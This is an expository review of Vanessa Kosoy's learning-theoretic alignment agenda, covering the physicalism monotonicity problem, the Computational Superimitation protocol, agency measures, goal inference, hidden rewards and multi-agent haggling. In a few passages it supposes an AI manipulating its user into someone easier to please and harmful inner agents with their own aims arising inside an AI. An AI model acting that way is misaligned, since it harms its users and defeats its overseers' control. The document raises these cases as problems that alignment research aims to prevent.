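The 2021 article calls monotonicity "the most objectionable feature of physicalism". People plainly can imagine lives or worlds that are worse than nothing, and Kosoy and Appel listed four possible explanations, starting with the one they found most plausible:

- People aren't perfect physicalists. Evolution had no need to make them so, and a separate theory might have to describe agents with a private viewpoint in a physical universe.
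- Something is wrong with the mathematics.
- Nobody can be certain that death is the end. A preference for death over a terrible life may reflect a belief in some chance of an afterlife.
- The strange conclusions are correct, and people should accept them.

When a reader asked how the framework could describe human beings, Kosoy answered, "The short answer is, I don't know." On the AXRP podcast in April 2022, she called monotonicity the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the theory and said she didn't think she and Appel understood it well.

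About a year after the article appeared, Kosoy reviewed it on LessWrong. She called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". She had worked mostly on bandits and made little progress on the theory's open problems, but she had found no new flaws. Physicalism remained her best guess about how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself. In April 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* offered only "wildly speculative explanations" of the monotonicity problem.

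In a later review comment, Kosoy called monotonicity by far the framework's biggest issue and reported a proposed solution, which an edit describes as "seemingly satisfactory". She never gave a probability or a date for solving the problem. Her view of its importance seems to have changed little in these years, and the main new development was the proposed solution.

### The conservative bridge transform

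Ogren published the definitions and proofs on 2 April 2025. He is married to Kosoy and credits her with all the mathematics, so his article isn't an independent check of her idea.

He begins by defining which beliefs about computations make sense. A "computationalist hypothesis" is a belief about γ and α that meets two conditions. The correct computational universe must be one that the physical facts leave open, and if they leave several open, the belief must allow that any of them could be correct. For example, the agent can't be sure that 7 × 9 = 63 unless something in the world has computed the product.

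The 2021 transform, which Ogren calls liberal, produces only some of these beliefs. Each of them includes the possibility that every program is running. His "conservative" transform works in four steps:

1. Apply the liberal transform.
2. Keep only the maximal contributions, which are those in which the world runs no more computations than Θ requires.
3. Wherever the physical facts leave several answers open, restore the possibility that each of them is correct.
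4. Add all mixtures, limits and smaller contributions, so that the result is again a convex set of the required kind.

This changes the agent's choice in the suffering example by giving it a reason to leave the computer off. If the computer is off and nothing else in the hypothesis depends on the program's output, the conservative transform implies that the program isn't running, and the loss is 0. If the computer is on and its screen shows the output, the program is running and the loss is 10.

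Ogren proved that the conservative transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis, and that it can produce every such hypothesis, including those in which certain programs don't run. He also proved that applying the transform to a computationalist hypothesis leaves it unchanged, which suggests that the transform neither loses nor adds information about computations that are already settled. These results assume finite sets, but he expects them to extend to infinitely many computational universes.

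Ogren's new transform also allows many more rules for evaluating copies. Under monotonicity, Kosoy and Appel's selfish agent counted only the best-off copy, but with the new transform an agent could also care about the copy that suffers most.

### The price of the solution

The conservative transform solves the problem by giving up the requirement that caused it. Under the liberal transform, making a hypothesis more precise never adds possibilities to the result, but under the conservative transform it can. Ogren gives a counterexample with one program, two possible answers and a single physical state. An agent that knows nothing about the answer concludes with confidence that the physical world doesn't run the program. If it then learns that the answer is 1, it concludes that the world does run the program.

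A more detailed physical description can have the same effect. Suppose a program's result appears on a screen and affects nothing else. If a hypothesis leaves out the screen, the conservative transform implies that the program isn't running. If the hypothesis includes the screen, the transform implies that the program is running. The agent may therefore be confident that no suffering is taking place only because its description of the world isn't detailed enough.

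Kosoy and Appel had considered a very similar repair in 2021. They described "taking the hull of maximal points" of the bridge transform as an easy way to avoid monotonicity, but objected that it spoils compatibility with more precise descriptions, and they expected this to harm the agent's ability to learn. Ogren's transform also uses maximal points. His third step makes the result a valid computationalist hypothesis, but it doesn't restore that compatibility.

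Nobody has shown whether the expected harm is real. With monotonicity removed, Ogren considers the lack of a learning theory the biggest gap in physicalism. Such a theory would require defining regret for a physicalist agent in a way that makes learning possible, then proving bounds on it. An agent that can assign negative value to computations might also have more trouble learning, because it might avoid running an experiment whose details include suffering. Ogren suggests that the agent may have to disregard the risk of suffering on one trusted computer.

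Under the new definition, mixtures and intersections of computationalist hypotheses are also computationalist hypotheses, which Ogren calls weak evidence that the concept is natural. He would also like to find a list of reasonable properties that only one bridge transform satisfies. Such a list might support the conservative version or lead to a better one.

In 2021, Kosoy and Appel wrote that they might discover a natural modification of the theory that allows non-monotonic agents. This is partly met, because the modification exists but may damage learning. The regret bounds they wanted and the extension to infinite sets are still open. They reported considerable progress on the extension and hoped to publish an article soon. They later added a pointer to related work, but Ogren's definitions still use finite sets. Direction 18 as a whole is partly met.

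### Quantum mechanics as a test

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of states, and the Born rule gives the probability of each measurement result. Physicists disagree about what happens during a measurement. In the Copenhagen interpretation, the combination collapses to a single result, while in the many-worlds interpretation, every result occurs in its own branch of the universe.

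Kosoy said on AXRP in April 2022 that a good theory of agents within the physical world ought to clear up this confusion. She proposed applying the Born rule to each measurable quantity separately and assuming nothing about how the quantities are correlated. She believed she could prove that the bridge transform then "reproduces all the normal predictions of quantum mechanics" and gives a single universe unless someone performs a strange experiment on themselves. She had only sketched the proof, except in some simple cases.

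Gergely Szűcs examined the idea in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which had appeared by April 2024. His model contains a quantum environment and an agent with a memory tape, and the whole system evolves without collapse. Because the liberal transform never rules out an observation, he calculated the highest probability that the observation doesn't occur.

Szűcs's model does not agree exactly with the Copenhagen interpretation, even for one particle with two equally likely results. Under Copenhagen, each result has a probability of one half of not occurring. In the model, the highest probability of a result not occurring is less than one half, so each result occurs with a probability above one half. These probabilities add up to more than one, so both results must sometimes occur, each seen by a different copy of the agent. Szűcs therefore describes the theory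 as "a form of many-worlds".

Szűcs did prove a weaker connection, by finding upper and lower bounds on the highest probability that no copy of the agent sees a given observation. This probability is close to 1 when the observation is very unlikely under the Born rule, and close to 0 when it is very likely. He also suspected that exact agreement, and perhaps a single copy of the agent, would return in the limit where the agent has many possible actions.

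The two interpretations can also give different expected losses. If the first measurement fixes the agent's loss forever, the physicalist agent expects a lower loss than the Copenhagen interpretation implies, because it gives more weight to the branch with the lower loss. But if the agent can always get from any state to any other, the best achievable average loss per step is the same under both interpretations in the long run. An optimal policy under either interpretation is then nearly optimal under the other.

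Szűcs also considered Wigner's friend, a thought experiment in which a friend measures a particle inside a laboratory and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. If the laboratory evolves without a collapse, a friend who believes that her measurement caused one will predict Wigner's results wrongly. In Szűcs's version, the friend's loss depends on what Wigner sees. The physicalist friend chooses the policy that is best without a collapse, whereas a friend who believes in collapse chooses a worse one.

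Szűcs's results therefore partly confirm Kosoy's expectation about the predictions, and they refute her expectation of a single universe for the simplest model. The test was also limited, because Szűcs assumed the Born rule instead of deriving it, and his model separates the agent from the environment, which physicalism is supposed to make unnecessary. He also used the liberal transform, where the agent is optimistic about losses because it counts only its best-off copy. The conservative version no longer requires the agent to count this way. Szűcs thought some of his results might still hold if the transform's definition changed, but he was considering a different change from this one.

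A commenter asked whether one could give an infra-Bayesian version of any mathematically precise interpretation, including rival interpretations with definite particle positions. If so, success with quantum mechanics would be little evidence for physicalism. Szűcs replied that in the usual approaches the expected loss depends on how one describes the world and divides it into branches, whereas physicalism is meant to provide losses that keep their meaning when the description changes. When the commenter still didn't see how this worked, Szűcs explained that one translates between descriptions by looking at which computations each contains, and that infra-Bayesianism is needed because the agent must remain uncertain about its own program.

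## Inferring goals and the proposed alignment protocol

A physicalist agent can work out which programs the world is running, and the theory treats a person as one of those programs. In Kosoy's proposed alignment protocol, Computational Superimitation, an AI would find its user among these programs, infer what the user wants, and pursue it with more computing power than the user has. Kosoy described the protocol as an informal model in April 2023, and it still appears to be one. The mathematics of inferring goals is also at an early stage. Her main conjecture about it was false as stated, and no proof of a repaired version has been found.

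### From PreDCA to Computational Superimitation

Kosoy first called the protocol PreDCA, for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. A precursor is any agent that could have prevented the AI from existing. Precursors include the engineer who switched the AI on, a cat that could have gnawed through the power cable, and distant aliens who could have invaded Earth. The AI would then have to pick out the user. It could look for the precursor whose actions affect it most quickly, or rule out agents that don't fit a rough scientific model of a human.

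Critics had little fixed text to work with. Soto (2022), in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*, warned that he was describing his own model of Kosoy's thinking and might misrepresent some of her views. He was sure she already knew about the problems he raised.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation and gave its simplest version as a procedure:

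1. The AI takes each hypothesis in its prior and identifies all the agents in the world that the hypothesis describes.
2. It identifies the user among them by causal closeness. For example, the AI might start up in a room where the user can read everything it prints and a camera shows it much of what the user does. Early in the AI's history, no other agent would be in such a short causal loop with it.
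3. It discards any hypothesis that contains no user or several users.
4. It infers the utility function of the user in each remaining hypothesis.
5. It chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, where each hypothesis counts the utility of its own user.

Suppose two hypotheses remain, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and they identify different candidates as the user. A policy that gives the first candidate a utility of 0.8 and the second 0.5 has an expected utility of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. A policy that gives them 0.6 and 0.9 scores slightly lower, at 0.69. Kosoy doubted that this was the best way to combine the candidates' interests. She suggested that the AI also infer each candidate's beliefs and then look for a bargain between the candidates, with the policy from step 5 as the fallback if they can't agree.

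The AI uses only the user's past from before it begins to influence them. Otherwise it might gain by changing the user into someone easier to please. This restriction loses less information than one might expect, because the AI is trying to identify the user as a program, which also determines what the user would have done in situations that never arose.

Kosoy hopes that detecting agents in this way will also settle where a person begins and ends. An AI that learns from sensors on someone's muscles might come to serve the sensors instead of the person. It is unclear whether a person's inputs are the light on the retina or the signals that reach the cortex, and whether inner speech counts as an output. She wrote that she didn't know how the method would answer these questions for real humans. She also warned that unless the threshold for what counts as an agent is right and the room contains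 no other agents, people would be risking the AI version of "The Fly", the film in which a machine merges a scientist with an insect.

The procedure assumes a single user. Kosoy left the extension to groups "as an exercise to the reader", though she speculated that the AI might arrange cooperation among everyone who could affect its creation. She later renamed the protocol again, to Computational Superimitation, to match the new name of its underlying theory, but the steps in the overview stayed the same.

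### Doing better than the person

"Superimitation" means pursuing another agent's goals significantly better than that agent does. An ordinary imitator of a chess player would copy the player's blunders along with the good moves. A superimitator would infer that the player wants to win and would look further ahead.

An AI can presumably infer a person's goals perfectly only if the person already pursues them perfectly, which leaves nothing to improve. If the person makes mistakes, the inferred goals will be somewhat wrong too, and those errors might cancel the benefit of the AI pursuing the goals more effectively. The AI therefore needs some other advantage over the person.

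Kosoy considered giving the AI more actions or better sensors, but found this disappointing because an AI should also be better at thinking. This approach could also go wrong if the user's goals refer only to experiences, because the AI might give itself the apparent experience of a person having a good time without benefiting the actual person. She preferred to give the AI faster hardware, so that it can run computations that the user can't. Her model of such an AI is the metacognitive agent, which can run programs and learn from their outputs as well as act on the outside world.

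### A measure of agency

The first step of the protocol requires a way to tell which programs are agents. Direction 17 proposes the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, or ADAM. For a policy π,

g(π) = max over U and M of [min K(π′) − K(U, M)],

where the minimum is over all policies π′ that achieve at least as much expected utility as π. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, which need not be attained.) U is a goal, in the form of a computable utility function. M is a programming language, which fixes the agent's Solomonoff prior. K is the length in bits of the shortest description.

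In words, the score is the minimum complexity of a policy that does at least as well as π on some goal, given some prior, minus the complexity of that goal and prior. If every such policy takes at least 5,000 bits to describe, and the goal and prior together take 1,200 bits, the score is at least 3,800. A rock scores close to zero because the policy of doing nothing has a very short description. The contrived goal of doing exactly what π does doesn't raise the score, because describing that goal takes about as many bits as describing π, so the two terms cancel.

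AIXI has an infinite score, because no computable policy serves its goal as well. A computable policy can't score much more than its own complexity. Kosoy therefore suggests reading the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. The measure also improves on Legg and Hutter's, because changing the programming language used to measure complexity shifts the score only by a bounded amount, and nobody has to choose the reward beforehand.

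PreDCA used a slightly different score, based on how rarely a random policy does as well as the agent at a given goal. If one random policy in 1,024 does as well, the goal gets log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, minus its complexity. A reader of an early summary pointed out that the result depends on how the random policies are drawn. Suppose a person's brain takes a thousand bits to describe (a real one would take vastly more) and the person makes a million yes-or-no choices. If all sequences of choices are equally likely, the contrived goal "act exactly like this brain" gets a million bits, minus a complexity of about a thousand, so it easily has the highest score. In the variants Kosoy listed in 2023, simple policies are more likely to be drawn. The brain's own policy then has a probability of at least about 2^−1000, so the contrived goal's score is at most about zero after subtracting its complexity.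 Kosoy slightly preferred the version based on complexity, and left open whether the variants agree up to a constant.

A more serious objection, from a commenter on the overview, is that powerful optimizers can be very simple. One can approximate AIXI with a general planning algorithm and a number that sets how long it runs. The Ackermann function grows so fast that a few dozen bits can specify an enormous running time. If the algorithm takes 5,000 bits and the number takes 50, the resulting policy scores at most about 5,050 by its real goal, however well it plans. A much weaker agent with a longer description could score higher.

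Kosoy replied that she was well aware of this and expected the current measure to be only a toy model. A realistic version would have to count the computing time a policy uses as well as the length of its description, and should ideally be based on the frugal universal prior. Detecting agents in practice therefore depends on another of the agenda's unsolved problems.

She also asked several questions about the toy model itself:

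- Can random choices produce agency? A long random string is almost certain to be complex, but Kosoy expected most random policies to be unagentic. She conjectured that the average score of randomly generated policies is at most about the complexity of the program that generates them.
- How densely do the possible scores lie? She wanted a function f, growing as slowly as possible, such that for every n some policy scores between n and f(n).
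- How agentic can a finite automaton be? The description of an automaton with n states takes at most on the order of n log n bits, which limits its score. She asked whether, for infinitely many n, some policy with n states has a score that grows at least in proportion to n.

Kosoy's later review comment lists no results on any of these, and none turned up elsewhere, so they are labeled "no report found".

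### The conjecture that failed

Direction 17.5 is about whether an agent's goal can be recovered from its policy. The natural candidates are the goals that give the policy its highest score, or close to it. Kosoy simplified the question by assuming that the agent's prior is known. Otherwise, different combinations of beliefs and goals can explain the same choice. Someone who carries an umbrella because they expect rain with a 20% chance and would lose 10 if caught in it makes the same choice as someone who expects rain with a 40% chance and would lose 5. When the prior and the goal are both unknown, she suggested trying to recover only their product.

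She then considered an ideal agent, whose policy is exactly AIXI for some computable utility function. Her conjecture was that if the same policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, those functions are "locally equivalent". This means that each infinite history of actions and observations has some initial stretch such that, among all histories that begin with that stretch,

U₁ = α × U₂ + β, with α > 0.

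The constants α and β can differ from one initial stretch to another. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't affect an agent's choices, so one can't expect to recover the function more precisely than up to such changes. Kosoy asked only for local equivalence because she thought a limited number of small changes in reward might leave the best policy unchanged.

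A commenter tested the conjecture in two ways. The first was to apply an increasing function, such as squaring, to the utilities, which leaves the best outcome the best. Kosoy answered that this changes expected utilities and hence an agent's choices. For example, an agent prefers a guaranteed utility of 0.6 to a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, which averages 0.5. After squaring, the guaranteed option falls to 0.36 while the coin toss still averages 0.5, so the preference reverses.

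The commenter's other idea was to change the utility function in states the policy never reaches. In Go, if some unusual position is worth −1.01 instead of −1, the winning strategy should stay the same. Kosoy called this a "good catch" and agreed that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false".

In her own counterexample, the best policy starts by going left. A second utility function is identical to the first, except that every history that starts by going right gets a utility of 0. Utilities in the conjecture range from 0 to 1, so this change can only make going right less attractive, and the same policy is still optimal. But the original function may give some histories on the right 0.2 and others 0.4, while the new one gives them all 0. No positive α can turn varying values into constant ones, so the two functions aren't locally equivalent.

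A preference for simple goals doesn't help here. The exception about going right makes the second goal slightly longer to describe, which would lower an ordinary agent's score. But AIXI's score is infinite under both goals, and subtracting a few more bits leaves it infinite.

The failure matters for the protocol because a capable AI may have options that its user never had. If a person's behaviour gives no information about the value of the paths they avoid, it is a poor guide once the AI has reason to take one of them. The counterexample shows that this notion of equivalence is too strict when the utility function can be any computable function of the whole history. It doesn't rule out inferring goals, and a weaker conjecture could restrict the utility functions or require equivalence on fewer histories.

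Kosoy suggested repairs in her reply and added a note to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that other versions of the conjecture "might be true". The original conjecture is refuted, and a repaired version is still open, with no known proof. No report has been found of progress on inferring the goals of imperfect agents.

### Hidden rewards

An AI can serve a person's goals only if the theory can express goals about things neither the person nor the AI observes, such as the number of people with malaria. Physicalism is one way to express such goals, because its loss functions refer to computations rather than to any agent's sensors. Direction 16, on hidden rewards, is another, and Kosoy thought the two might be compatible.

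The approach starts from an ontology, which has a set of states, a rule for what the agent observes in each state, and a rule for which states can follow each action. As in other infra-Bayesian hypotheses, the last rule can leave much of the world's behaviour unspecified. The reward depends on the state and the action. A hypothesis about the real world can be far more detailed, as long as it maps each of its states to one of the ontology's states. For example, a utility function about malaria could use an ontology whose states record only the number of people infected, whatever else the hypothesis describes.

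Hidden rewards are harder to learn than visible ones, even without traps. Suppose an AI sends one of two medicines to a distant village every day and never hears back. One medicine works and earns a reward of 1, and the other does nothing. The AI can switch medicines at any time, so no mistake is irreversible. But it never learns which medicine works, so whatever it does, there is a possible world in which it loses at least half a unit of reward per day on average.

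The theory of partial monitoring classifies the regret bounds that are possible when a learner doesn't see its own rewards, in problems without changing states. Direction 16.1 is to extend that theory to environments with states. Kosoy knew of a class of "instrumental" reward functions that an agent can learn to maximize. Roughly, these depend only on how the environment would respond to every future course of action. They are hard to write down, and Direction 16.2 is to determine which hidden rewards are equivalent to rewards of a similar kind. A further question is whether planning under uncertainty is feasible in a simple class of these environments without traps, even where learning is impossible. No report has been found on either direction or on this question.

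Research has progressed further on "undogmatic" ontologies, which are compatible with every possible pattern of observations. Suppose an ontology is dogmatic: it has only two states, "lamp on" and "lamp off", and requires them to alternate. If the agent sees the lamp on twice in a row, nothing in the real world corresponds to its goals any more. Kosoy argued that an agent's values shouldn't restrict what it can expect to see in this way, since nothing guarantees that the world will match them.

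Permissiveness alone is easy to achieve. An ontology could have two states, "many patients" and "few patients", with no connection to what the agent sees. But then the agent could never learn from its observations which state it was in. Kosoy wanted an ontology and a reward that satisfied several conditions together, which she thought was tricky. Her one example used a separate state for every way the environment could respond in future, and she wrote that she didn't even know whether the set of states could be finite.

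She later crossed out that remark and added a link to a method for constructing many examples, "including finite ones", so the answer is yes. Finite ontologies are useful because a person or a program can write them down in full, but their existence doesn't guarantee that any of them captures what people care about.

In her review comment, Kosoy reported that Szűcs was studying the theory of hidden rewards. He had started from an idea in one of her short posts, probably the same construction, and had found "some interesting combinatorial objects" beyond what she described there. She announced no paper on this work, although she announced papers on two other projects in the same list. Direction 16 counts as partly met, because the question about finite ontologies has been answered but the general characterization she wanted is still open.

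### What a proof of alignment would have to show

Under Kosoy's proposed criterion, an AI is aligned if it approximately maximizes the user's expected utility, calculated with the user's own beliefs. From the user's point of view, no other AI would be a better choice. The criterion concerns the beliefs the AI starts with, so the AI can still collect more evidence than the user and reach better conclusions.

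The criterion therefore has one part about goals and another about beliefs. For goals, Kosoy had to decide whether people are physicalist agents or agents with a privileged viewpoint. The monotonicity problem made the physicalist option hard to accept, though the solution she has since proposed may remove that obstacle. She also considered an AI that gives the privileged viewpoint to its user instead of itself, but had only a rough sketch of how this would work.

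Her treatment of beliefs relies on an informal conjecture that two physicalist agents in the same universe will come to similar conclusions if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Suppose hypothetical simulators have a reason to recreate Alice's experiences because she is powerful, but have no reason to simulate Bob. If each treats their own viewpoint as special, Alice may suspect she is in a simulation while Bob does not. But if Alice observes Bob closely, a convincing simulation of her experiences must include him. A physicalist Bob counts that simulation as one of the places where his program runs, so he should take the possibility of being in a simulation as seriously as she does.

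One objection is that the simulators could succeed with only a crude copy of Bob. Kosoy answers that the copy would still have to be good enough to fool Alice, and that the AI's method for detecting agents could accept crude copies if necessary. No proof of the conjecture has been found, and it would have to be stated precisely before it could be proved.

Kosoy wrote that, as far as she could tell, the protocol was "the only protocol that has a story for robust inner alignment", meaning an explanation of how to prevent an AI from developing harmful agents inside itself. The protocol stops one way this could happen, in which the AI adopts a false hypothesis that contains such an agent. A reader of a summary of PreDCA pointed out that harmful agents could also arise because a real AI can't examine every policy. An imperfect search for a good policy might produce subsystems that are good at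 surviving the search and have their own aims.

The protocol alone doesn't resolve this, because it specifies only what the AI should maximize. Kosoy expects the foundational theory to provide both the algorithm and guarantees about its behaviour. Her claim about inner alignment therefore depends on the success of the work on priors and regret bounds. It is also a claim about having an explanation, which is weaker than claiming that the explanation is correct.

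### The phases of the plan

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy planned to develop the protocol in these phases:

1. Informal model: mathematical ideas inspire the protocol, but it isn't fully rigorous. She wrote that this was "where we are now".
2. Toy model: the protocol is rigorous, but its assumptions are completely unrealistic. Researchers prove things about it, including alignment, and gradually make the assumptions more realistic.
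3. Semi-realistic model: people could conceivably build the AI, at least in a utopian scenario with no competition and plenty of time.
4. Implementation: engineers build a real system and check that it satisfies the assumptions of the proof.

The toy model could advance in stages. At first, its calculations would only need to be possible in principle, or perhaps not even that. Next, their running time might grow as a power of the number of states in a hypothesis, which is still far too slow for a world of many objects. In the final stage, the running time would grow only as a power of the length of the hypothesis's description, which could be a few hundred bits.

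Kosoy gave no dates or probabilities for these phases. She expected most work on the protocol to be "at best second priority" until the foundational theory was much more advanced, so slow progress on it is consistent with her plan. She also said that the protocol isn't the main reason for the agenda and that she expects the theory to help analyze other alignment proposals.

Based on the latest evidence, the protocol is still in the first phase. In her review comment, Kosoy mentioned it only as something that would benefit from a solution to the monotonicity problem. In her undated funding proposal, she called it "one candidate approach" and didn't include it among her group's three main areas of work. One of those areas, metacognitive agents, could eventually give the AI its advantage over the user. But a rigorous toy model would need a formal definition of the user and a theorem about alignment,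 and neither has appeared, so the plan keeps the label "still open".

Someone later said they hoped Kosoy and Appel wouldn't decide on their own that they had solved alignment and then build a superintelligence. Kosoy replied that she did hope to build one based on Computational Superimitation or a successor, but only once the theory was "much, much more developed". She would also want to reduce its assumptions to a simple core, check them against physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology, and test them on scaled-down models.

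Her last condition was that waiting for stronger evidence was no longer feasible, because other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to pause. She said she would support a global moratorium that included her own group, but without one, she wouldn't promise to wait for an academic consensus. She gave no date for any of this. The small-scale experiments are more specific than anything in the 2023 plan, but her answer also confirms that she considered the theory far from ready.

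## Unplanned results and directions without a reported result

About a year after the 2023 overview listed 18 directions, one of Kosoy's students published an approach to interactions between agents that wasn't on the list. Kosoy came to consider it the most promising one. Nine of the 18 listed directions have no reported result.

### Cooperation between agents that learn

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets a reward of 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. A player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 2. That outcome isn't Pareto-efficient, because at least one player could do better without the other doing worse.

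Cooperation can be stable when the same players meet repeatedly, since each can punish the other for defecting. But constant defection is stable too, as are many patterns in between, and classical game theory doesn't determine which one the players will reach. Kosoy wants to prove that agents who learn from experience end up near an efficient pattern, even if nobody designed them to be compatible. In 2023 she had a straightforward answer only for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, because each player can treat the other as Murphy.

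### Infra-Bayesian haggling

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* (Gabor, 2024) develops a draft of Kosoy's into a learning algorithm for repeated games. Each player knows their own rewards and starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the others behave, with a prior weight for each. The players' lists and weights can differ. Each player then follows these steps:

1. Discard every hypothesis that conflicts with the moves so far.
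2. Of the remaining hypotheses, keep those with the highest guaranteed reward, which is what the player can secure if the hypothesis is true.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to the prior weights.
4. Work out the best policy if that hypothesis is true.
5. Follow the policy until another player makes a move that the hypothesis rules out, then return to step 1.

A hypothesis has a finite number of states. For each state and each action of the player, it lists the moves the other players might make, without giving probabilities, so a single unlisted move refutes it. Every player's hypotheses include one that allows any move, so it can't be refuted. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who has only this hypothesis left will defect, which guarantees a reward of 1.

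Suppose Alice and Bob play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and both start with the most attractive hypothesis, that the other always cooperates. Each defects in the hope of getting a payoff of 3, sees the other defect and drops the hypothesis. They then try hypotheses that would let them exploit the other in most rounds, and these fail too. Both gradually lower their demands until they are compatible, for example at a payoff of 2 each.

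They still have to start cooperating at the same time, so many of the hypotheses contain a "password", a sequence of moves after which the other player will supposedly cooperate for as long as the first player does. Suppose Alice's password is defect, cooperate, defect, and Bob's is defect, defect, cooperate, defect, defect. In round 4, Alice cooperates and expects Bob to do the same, but he is still entering his password and defects. Alice drops her hypothesis and draws another, which happens to have a one-move password. She enters it in round 5, while Bob enters the last move of his. Both cooperate from round 6 on, as both hypotheses predict, so neither has a reason to switch again.

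The passwords are a kind of superstition, since neither player's moves have this power over the other. They give each player many hypotheses with the same guaranteed reward but different timing, so that the players have many chances to coincide.

The result depends on the players' priors. If Alice has slightly fewer ambitious hypotheses than Bob, she runs out of them sooner and lowers her demands first. They may then both cooperate in some rounds, while in the others Alice cooperates and Bob defects. If each pattern takes up half the rounds, Alice averages 1 and Bob averages 2.5. If Alice has far fewer ambitious hypotheses, she will probably fall back on the irrefutable one and defect forever. Bob can then do no better than defect as well, so he ends up worse off than if the difference were small.

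Gabor proved a guarantee for a single player. If one of the player's hypotheses is true, a sufficiently patient player gets at least approximately the reward that this hypothesis guarantees. As in Kosoy's bandit algorithm, the player can be optimistic because it loses only a limited amount of reward for each refuted hypothesis. The proof requires that, under every hypothesis, the player can always return to the starting state. This excludes an opponent who responds to one defection by defecting forever.

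Gabor conjectures, but has not proved, that the players will cooperate. For games with a single efficient outcome, she expects the players to find it if their hypotheses can be complex enough, the passwords vary enough in length, and password hypotheses keep a minimum share of the prior weight. For two-player games in general, she conjectures that play settles into either a nearly efficient outcome or one where one player gets only what they could have secured alone and the other does as well as they can given that. The players may accidentally refute too many password hypotheses while their demands are still incompatible, so Gabor suggests using hypotheses that tolerate small deviations.

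With three or more players, some can form a coalition, and efficiency is no longer guaranteed. In one of Gabor's examples, each of three players names a partner. Two players who name each other get a good reward, and the third does badly. Two of them eventually settle into a partnership, although each player's expected reward at the outset would have been higher if everyone had avoided partnerships.

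The hypotheses also can't represent a player who defects at random with a fixed probability, except through the hypothesis that anything can happen. Gabor lists an extension to random behaviour as future work.

In a review comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, probably from 8 December 2024, Kosoy wrote that this approach to multi-agent systems did not exist when she wrote the overview and that it "currently seems like the most promising direction". In a later, undated review of *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, she called the work potentially important but wrote that "the jury is still very much out". She considered the argument for convergence so informal that there was "not even a rigorous conjecture at present". She also said that she wasn't impartial, because she had guided the work, and that earlier research on "aspiration-based" learning algorithms contained somewhat similar ideas.

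Kosoy remained very uncertain about what a theory of several agents would look like. She thought it quite unlikely that no such theory exists, and she found three possibilities plausible. Strong guarantees might hold only between agents of the same type. A general theory might need principles that make sense only for groups. Or everything might follow from principles for a single agent, such as regret bounds. She gave no probabilities for these three.

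### Ambidistributions

In her review comment, Kosoy also called ambidistributions "a cute new mathematical gadget" for formalizing control. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis about an outcome assigns each utility function its worst-case expected value. An ambidistribution instead assigns each utility function the value an agent can secure when the agent controls some things, other things follow known probabilities, and the rest are unpredictable.

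Suppose an agent sets a switch, a machine tosses a fair coin, and a stranger turns a dial to red or blue. If the agent gets 1 unit of utility when the switch is on, the ambidistribution gives this utility function a value of 1. If the agent instead gets the unit when the coin lands heads, the value is 0.5, and if it depends on the dial pointing to red, the value is 0. One way to obtain an ambidistribution is from a game against an opponent:

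Q(u) = max over θ of min over η of the expected value of u.

Here u is the utility function, θ is the agent's strategy (which may be random), and η is the opponent's. In general, Kosoy requires that Q(u) never falls when u rises, and that multiplying u by a positive number or adding a constant changes Q(u) in the same way.

One application is a definition of an environment without traps. From every state, the agent must be able to secure at least as much in the long run as it could from the starting state, whatever its utility function over states. Kosoy claimed that an agent can learn any such environment with finitely many states, even if the hypotheses are imprecise. She believed that all or most of her claims about ambidistributions were true, but hadn't written all the proofs in detail.

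### Metacognitive agents

Metacognitive agents were Direction 6 on the 2023 list, and Kosoy has since come to consider them more important. Such an agent runs programs through an internal interface and learns from the outputs. After running a program on a thousand inputs, it may be able to predict the program's output on the next input without running it.

The main motivation is that traps make it infeasible to calculate the best plan. Running most programs does no irreversible harm, so an agent can experiment with computations more freely than with the world. Kosoy suggests giving the agent a program that generates possible worlds according to its prior. The consequences of a plan then become facts about computations, which the agent can gradually learn. If it survives long enough, its plans should approach the best ones for its prior. It might even learn how to improve its own learning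 algorithm.

This helps when a plan is hard to calculate, but not when the agent lacks information about the world. If one of two identical doors leads to a trap and the agent has no evidence about which, it can't find out by running programs. The assumption that programs are harmless also has exceptions, such as code that exploits a hardware flaw. Kosoy thought slightly randomizing the code might help.

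Kosoy's first suggested step builds on known algorithms that learn finite automata from counterexamples. Nobody supplies an agent with counterexamples, but it can use its current guess to predict a program's outputs and treat each wrong prediction as a counterexample. Kosoy wanted to turn this into a planning method.

In her review comment, she reported "multiple developments" on metacognitive agents, which she summarized in short posts and a recorded talk. She wrote that the framework "seems increasingly important, but an in-depth analysis is still pending". Direction 6 counts as partly met because of these developments and because the results on string machines are relevant to one of its other steps. No planning algorithm with a proven guarantee is known.

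### Directions without a reported result

The table covers the directions that earlier sections didn't assess.

| Direction | Aim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Use a preference for simple hypotheses to get guarantees when no hypothesis is entirely true | No report found |
| 5 | Limit regret according to how far the truth is from the nearest hypothesis | No report found |
| 6 | Develop agents that run programs and learn from the outputs | Partly met |
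| 7 | Determine how closely a fast algorithm can approximate the best plan in a world with traps | No report found |
| 8 | Start from known safe actions and use them to discover others | No report found |
| 9 | Learn an environment whose states the agent must work out from its history | Partly met, by other researchers |
| 10 | Require reversibility only in the part of the world the agent can affect | No report found |
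| 12 | Define regret so that it doesn't penalize ignorance of random information | No report found |
| 13 | Study learning in large populations of randomly matched players | No report found |
| 14 | Derive cooperation from a theory of players who don't always choose the best reply | No report found |
| 15 | Derive cooperation between exact or approximate copies of an agent | No report found |

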